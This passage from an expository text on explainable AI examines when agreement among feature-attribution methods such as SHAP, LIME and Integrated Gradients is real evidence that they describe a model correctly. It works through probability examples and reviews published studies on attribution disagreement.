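Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bike-rental data with three types of model. The table shows how much disagreement remained on test data, as a percentage of the disagreement without splits. The second row compares pure effects that draw values for absent features from the whole population with pure effects that use only values plausible given the known feature.

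| Remaining disagreement | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure versus full effects | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Population-wide versus plausible values | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |

Three levels of splits, which give at most eight regions, removed most of the disagreement on this dataset without making the explanation very complicated. In one analysis the regions also made sense, separating working days, when bike use peaked at rush hour, from other days, when it peaked in the afternoon.

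GRANITE works less well when effects change gradually, because it may then need many regions. Herbinger and colleagues note that full agreement can require more splits than a person could easily interpret. They minimised disagreement from interactions and from correlated features in separate runs. The agreement also comes partly from answering a narrower question within each region. Once we split on the second payslip, that payslip is the same for everyone in a region and no longer receives a score. Its importance shows up only in the difference between the two regions, so a user needs to see both.

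## When is agreement among methods evidence that they are right?

People tend to trust an attribution more when a second method gives a similar one. Agreement sets, agreement weights and the filtered voting rules rely on the same intuition.

Agreement among methods is evidence that they are right to the extent that they are more likely to agree when they are right than when they are wrong. If two methods would give the same answer whether or not it was right, for example because one is a faster version of the other, their agreement is not evidence for it.

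### Two methods and ten features

Suppose two methods each try to identify the most important of a model's ten features, using the same definition of importance. Each method is right 60% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine features at random.

If the methods' errors are independent, both are right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases. Both are wrong in 16% of cases, but they select the same wrong feature in only one-ninth of those, or 1.8% of all cases. So they agree in 37.8% of cases, and when they agree they are right 36/37.8 = 95% of the time.

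Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to adapt:

odds of being right after agreement = odds before × P(agree | first method right) / P(agree | first method wrong)

The odds that the first method is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The second method names the same feature 60% of the time if the first is right and 4.4% of the time if the first is wrong. The ratio of these rates is 13.5, so agreement multiplies the odds by 13.5, to about 20 to 1.

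Now suppose the second method copies the first half the time and works independently otherwise. It then agrees 80% of the time when the first method is right and 52% of the time when the first is wrong. The ratio is only 1.5, so agreement raises the chance that they are right from 60% to 70%. If the second method always copies the first, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 60%.

| Relation between the methods | How often they agree | Right when they agree | First method right when they disagree |
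|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 38% | 95% | 39% |
| Second copies first half the time | 69% | 70% | 39% |
| Second always copies first | 100% | 60% | (never happens) |
| Independent, but every error falls on the same wrong feature | 52% | 69% | 50% |

The last row covers methods that share no code and never copy each other but tend to make the same mistake, such as highlighting a sharp edge in a photograph when the classifier ignores that edge. Their agreement provides about as much evidence as agreement between the half-copying pair. This shared error also limits the gain from averaging.

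In the first three rows, the more often two methods agree, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. A pool of closely related methods will therefore appear reliable on almost every prediction, whether or not its attributions are good.

The result also depends on the 60%. If each method is right only 20% of the time, independent agreement raises the chance that they are right to just 36%. Nobody can compute the 95% or the 70% for a real network, but the calculation is useful for comparing pools of methods. An occlusion score that matches a gradient score should count for more than two gradient scores that match, provided the occlusion and gradient methods have the same target.

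### How much agreement chance produces

Agreement should also exceed what unrelated rankings would produce. If two methods each pick five of 20 features at random, they share 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 features on average. They share at least two features 37% of the time and at least three 7% of the time. Three such lists have 20 × (1/4)³ = 0.31 features in common on average. So one feature shared by two top-5 lists is no more than chance would produce, but one feature shared by three lists is some evidence.

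The overlap expected by chance is high when there are few features. With seven features, as in the COMPAS data, two random top-5 lists share 3.6 features on average and always share at least three, so the lowest possible top-5 overlap is 60%. The chance level is 50% for pairwise rank agreement and zero for rank correlations.

Random lists are a lenient baseline for agreement because some features matter for nearly every input. If income dominates a credit model, LIME's list for one applicant will probably resemble SHAP's list for a different applicant. Comparing the two methods across different applicants would show how much of their agreement is specific to the individual prediction.

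### Agreement as evaluation

Some researchers have tested a new method by checking whether it agrees with an established one. The practice grew out of a debate about attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word in a language model draws on the others. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights are not explanations, partly because they correlate weakly with gradient times input and with occlusion. Other researchers then altered the attention mechanism and cited a higher correlation with Integrated Gradients as progress.

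Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested what such comparisons can show. They trained two kinds of text classifier: an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Two of the five datasets required judging the sentiment of a film review, and the other three required comparing two pieces of text. They explained 500 test examples from each dataset with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, and ranked all the words.

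The average Kendall's τ between methods was 0.27. Ignoring ties, this means two methods put about 63% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The average τ was 0.43 on the LSTM but only 0.11 on DistilBERT, where two methods agreed on the order of about 55% of pairs.

These averages leave out two pairs of closely related methods. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP reached a τ of 0.97 on one of the LSTM's sentiment tasks, and even on DistilBERT they scored between 0.39 and 0.55. Including both pairs would raise DistilBERT's average from 0.11 to 0.19, but only because we would be counting more near-duplicates.

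Neely and colleagues reject the idea that agreement measures quality. If it did, at most one of the methods could be close to the ideal explanation of DistilBERT, since two methods close to the same ideal would also be close to each other. But a ranking of words captures only a small part of what the model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. People can't always choose between them either. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, it isn't clear which word is more important. Attributions A and B in the three-feature example illustrate this.

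The argument also applies to high agreement. Changing a model's attention until it correlates with Integrated Gradients makes the two more similar, but this is an improvement only if Integrated Gradients already explained the model correctly.

Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation can't be used to evaluate methods unless the correct ranking is known, but that it can show how theoretical properties work out in practice. For example, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their average correlation was only 0.28, so users can't treat them as interchangeable. This use of rank correlation is sensible because it doesn't treat agreement as a measure of quality.

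### Agreement that the mathematics guarantees

Sometimes we can predict that methods will agree before running them. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs represented the activity of GPT-2 Small, a small language model, with 32,768 features. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the features' activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then attributed the probe's output to the features using SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

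The slope of a linear probe is the same everywhere, so all three methods reduce to one formula:

scoreⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − μⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the probe's weight on feature j, xⱼ is the feature's activation and μⱼ is its average activation in a background sample. The three rankings correlate perfectly. Xie and Al-Moubayed correctly treat this as a check on their code rather than a finding.

To test the shared scores, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The sizes of the scores had a modest but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.26 with the sizes of the effects. For direction, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's raw weights did worse on size (0.10) but better on direction (0.41).

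Three methods in perfect agreement indicated roughly which features mattered, but not the direction of each feature's effect. However, the experiment measures effects on GPT-2, while the attributions explain the probe, a classifier trained on top of GPT-2, and they describe the probe exactly. The low correlations may only mean that GPT-2 uses the features differently than the probe does.

The missing direction probably has a simpler cause as well. Xie and Al-Moubayed average each feature's score over 2,000 sentences. By the formula above, the result is wⱼ times the gap between the average activation in those sentences and the average in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are samples of the same kind of review, so the gap should be mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to arbitrary. For example, if a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50, a background sample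 that averages 0.48 gives a score of 0.04, and one that averages 0.53 gives −0.06. All three methods used the same background sample, so this noise was identical in all three sets of scores.

A second probe, a small neural network, allowed the methods to differ. Their rankings of 116 features by importance correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the measured effects they were supposed to predict at only 0.20 to 0.28, and the correlations for direction were again indistinguishable from zero.

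In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activations had changed. After they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the score that the three methods share ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. The methods agreed perfectly both times, so their agreement could not have revealed that the second set of scores was useless.

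### Agreement produced by training

A developer can also make methods agree by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* introduces a training procedure called PEAR (post hoc explainer agreement regularisation), which adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × [μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson]

Spearman is the rank correlation between two methods' attributions for the same input, and Pearson is the ordinary correlation. λ sets the weight of agreement relative to accuracy, and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. The printed formula adds the correlations, which would train the network to make the methods disagree, so the software presumably subtracts them. Both methods have to be differentiable, and the researchers chose plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

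They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On house-price data the network had not seen, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods in the loss rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not in the loss, rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity prices, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

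The researchers suspected that the extra term makes networks more linear, because the gradient at a point equals the average gradient along a path when the slope is constant. They tested this by fitting a linear function to the network's output on random planes through the data. The fit improved as λ rose. But weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, improved the fit by a similar amount and left agreement almost unchanged, so they concluded that linearity alone is not enough to produce agreement. This result may be due partly to their measure of linearity, the absolute error of the fit. Weight decay tends to shrink a network's outputs, which could reduce this error without making the slopes any more uniform.

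If training replaced min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3 in the three-feature example with its closest linear version, 0.25 + 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3, then occlusion, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would all return (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). They would all be right about the new model, but it behaves differently from the original. Withdrawing one payslip lowers the new model's score by 0.5, whereas it did not change the original model's score.

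PEAR may therefore be a good way to obtain a model that is easier to explain. It doesn't make the original model's attributions any more trustworthy, and it makes agreement a weaker check on the new one. The researchers suggest that consensus can serve as a sanity check, but an auditor who accepts it as a sign of quality gives developers a reason to train for agreement.

They tested whether consensus training had made the explanations meaningless by adding random features with no predictive value to the data and counting how often at least one appeared among the top five. A random ranking would include one in its top five more than 98% of the time. After consensus training, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to under 1% for SmoothGrad on the bank-marketing data. This rules out the worst case, in which the methods agree on nonsense, though a method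 can rank the random features last and still misstate how the model uses the real ones.

Choosing the model has a similar effect to training it. In *EXAGREE*, Li, Deng and Barnard (2024) search a set of models with nearly equal accuracy for one whose feature ranking matches the ranking a stakeholder expects. They assume in their evaluation that higher agreement between rankings implies greater faithfulness. But a lender who expects income to rank first, and searches until it does, learns that such a model exists, and the match is not evidence that the attribution describes that model correctly.

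### Agreement between equally accurate models

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that agreement can be informative. In 42.5% of the 181 papers it reviewed, business researchers trained a model, explained it with SHAP or LIME, and then treated the explanation as a finding about customers or markets.

One study tested whether explanations of a model match the rules that generated its data. It simulated 81 datasets from known rules, varying the number of features, the correlation between features, and the number of nonlinear and interaction terms. The explanations matched the rules well on average but poorly for some datasets, even when the model predicted well. In one dataset, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another that was almost equally accurate.

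They then asked whether disagreement among models could identify the bad cases. For each dataset they took the ten most accurate models, whose accuracies were all within 3% of each other, ranked the features in each with the same method, and averaged the rank correlations between every pair of models. They also recorded how often the models made the same predictions. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with how well the explanations matched the true rule.

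| Method and type of agreement | Match on order of importance | Match on direction of effects |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, models' explanations agree | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| SHAP, models' predictions agree | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| LIME, models' explanations agree | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| LIME, models' predictions agree | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Agreement between explanations was good evidence that the order of importance was right, but weak evidence that the direction was. Agreement between predictions was almost no evidence about the order, which makes sense because models can make the same prediction using different features.

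This fits the probability argument. The ten models came from different algorithms, such as boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, and each could separately settle on the wrong features. When many models fit the data equally well, the ten settle on different features. They aren't fully independent, since they all learned from the same data, and Wang and colleagues say that agreement does not guarantee a correct explanation.

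The result doesn't carry over directly to several attribution methods applied to one model. Wang and colleagues compared models, not methods, and measured how well explanations matched the process that generated the data. An attribution can match that process and still misdescribe the model, as in the tests on synthetic data. Someone who wants to know about the model needs several methods that could fail independently, and explaining ten models with SHAP uses only one method.

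### Agreement between attributions and rules

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of one model from more distant sources. Its tool displays attributions from TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for tree models), KernelSHAP and LIME beside the if-then rules inside a random forest. The tool colours each range of a feature's values by its average attribution and marks how many rules for the chosen class use that range.

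Kathirgamanathan and colleagues trained a forest to predict bad credit risk for 1,000 German loan applicants. According to all three attribution methods, having less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings raised the predicted risk, and many rules for bad risk included that condition. The methods also broadly agreed that long loans and large loan amounts raised the risk, and the rules supported this too. The researchers regard these as their strongest conclusions because they are unlikely to be artefacts of one technique.

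For applicants' other instalment plans, however, the three attribution methods agreed with each other and the rules contradicted them. The agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared, since TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values.

That doesn't mean the rules were right. A rule that applies to two applicants adds as much to the count as one that applies to two hundred, so the counts measure how often a condition appears in the forest's rules, not how far it moves the prediction. In a second case study, on weather data, one feature appeared in many rules for all three classes but had attributions close to zero. The conflict over instalment plans may therefore arise because the methods measure different things. Changing that entry for a sample of applicants and recording the forest's output would show which way it moves the prediction.

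The case studies show how to look for agreement, but they do not test whether agreement predicts accuracy. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues judged agreement by eye and had no correct attribution to compare with. Some of the disagreement also seems to come from the methods' settings. For applicants' age, TreeSHAP and LIME gave similar patterns, while KernelSHAP's attributions stayed close to zero for all but the youngest. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so they should not differ like that on the same forest unless they treat absent features differently or one of them used too few samples.

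### Is disagreement a useful warning?

In the ten-feature example, disagreement is more robust evidence than agreement. When the two methods name different features, the first method's chance of being right falls from 60% to 39%, whether the second method copies it half the time or never. Copying makes disagreement rarer but doesn't change this figure, because the methods can disagree only when the second one works independently. Neither method is right in 23% of disagreements, so picking one of the two answers is not a safe way to resolve them.

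This assumes that both methods estimate the same thing. Methods with different targets can disagree when both are right.

Disagreement among methods is a useful warning only if it is more common when something is wrong. Methods disagree about nearly every prediction of a model like DistilBERT, so disagreement alone can't separate good attributions from bad ones. A disagreement that is unusually large for that model and those methods would be more informative.

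In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) found that attribution methods can disagree without differing consistently in measured faithfulness. They asked ChatGPT to classify 100 film reviews and score how much each word mattered to its answer, then compared these self-explanations with occlusion and LIME on five faithfulness tests. Every pair of methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered, but no method consistently scored best. On comprehensiveness, for example, occlusion scored 0.20, LIME 0.27, and the self-explanations 0.27 when the model gave its classification first. With ordinary classifiers, by contrast, methods that disagree have usually also differed clearly in faithfulness.

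Huang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The tests may be too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods may be mediocre and miss a much better explanation. There is good evidence that the tests are too weak. One test correlates each word's score with the effect of deleting that word. Occlusion scores are those effects, so occlusion should do best by a wide margin, but every method scored between −0.03 and 0.02. ChatGPT's stated confidence seldom changed when a single word was deleted, so most of the effects were tied and their ranking was largely random. The self-explanations also had many ties. When ChatGPT explained before classifying, it used an average of only 2.7 different scores per review, for reviews of about 18 words.

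A third possibility is that the methods are equally good at different things. If one removal in five takes out x1 and x2 together and the rest take out only one of them, attributions A and B both have an average squared error of 0.2, so they tie on this test even though they rank the features in opposite orders.

Huang and colleagues have not shown that disagreement is harmless, because their tests could not have detected much harm. Their results do show that a large disagreement doesn't prove that at least one method did badly on the faithfulness tests. Disagreement is a reason to check whether the methods have the same target and enough samples, and then to test the disputed features on the model itself.

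### When agreement counts

Agreement among attribution methods is good evidence that they describe a model correctly when these conditions hold:

- The methods estimate the same quantity. If they estimate different quantities, agreement can still show that the answer doesn't depend on the question, as with x3, which gets 0.4 from every method. It can't show that the methods have answered a question that none of them asked. Occlusion and gradient times input agree that x1 and x2 score zero, and removing both still lowers the output by 1.0.
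- They could have failed separately. Two methods that use the same gradients, the same baseline and the same background sample share most of their opportunities for error. Changing the background sample for one of them is a cheap test of how much of the agreement comes from it.
- They agree more than they would without the model's help. Besides the chance level, one can compute the agreement after replacing the network's weights with random numbers. If two heat maps still match, the match comes from the image or from the methods' design.
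- Nobody trained the model, selected it or adjusted the methods' settings to make them agree. Otherwise the agreement shows that the adjustment worked.
- The conclusion is about the model. Whether the model has learned something true about applicants or patients is a separate question, for which agreement between independently trained models is more relevant.

Few published comparisons establish all five, and the second is the hardest. Researchers could build models to follow a known rule and record how often two methods agree on a wrong feature. The measured rate might not transfer to a large network, but it would replace the assumption that the methods err independently with an estimate.
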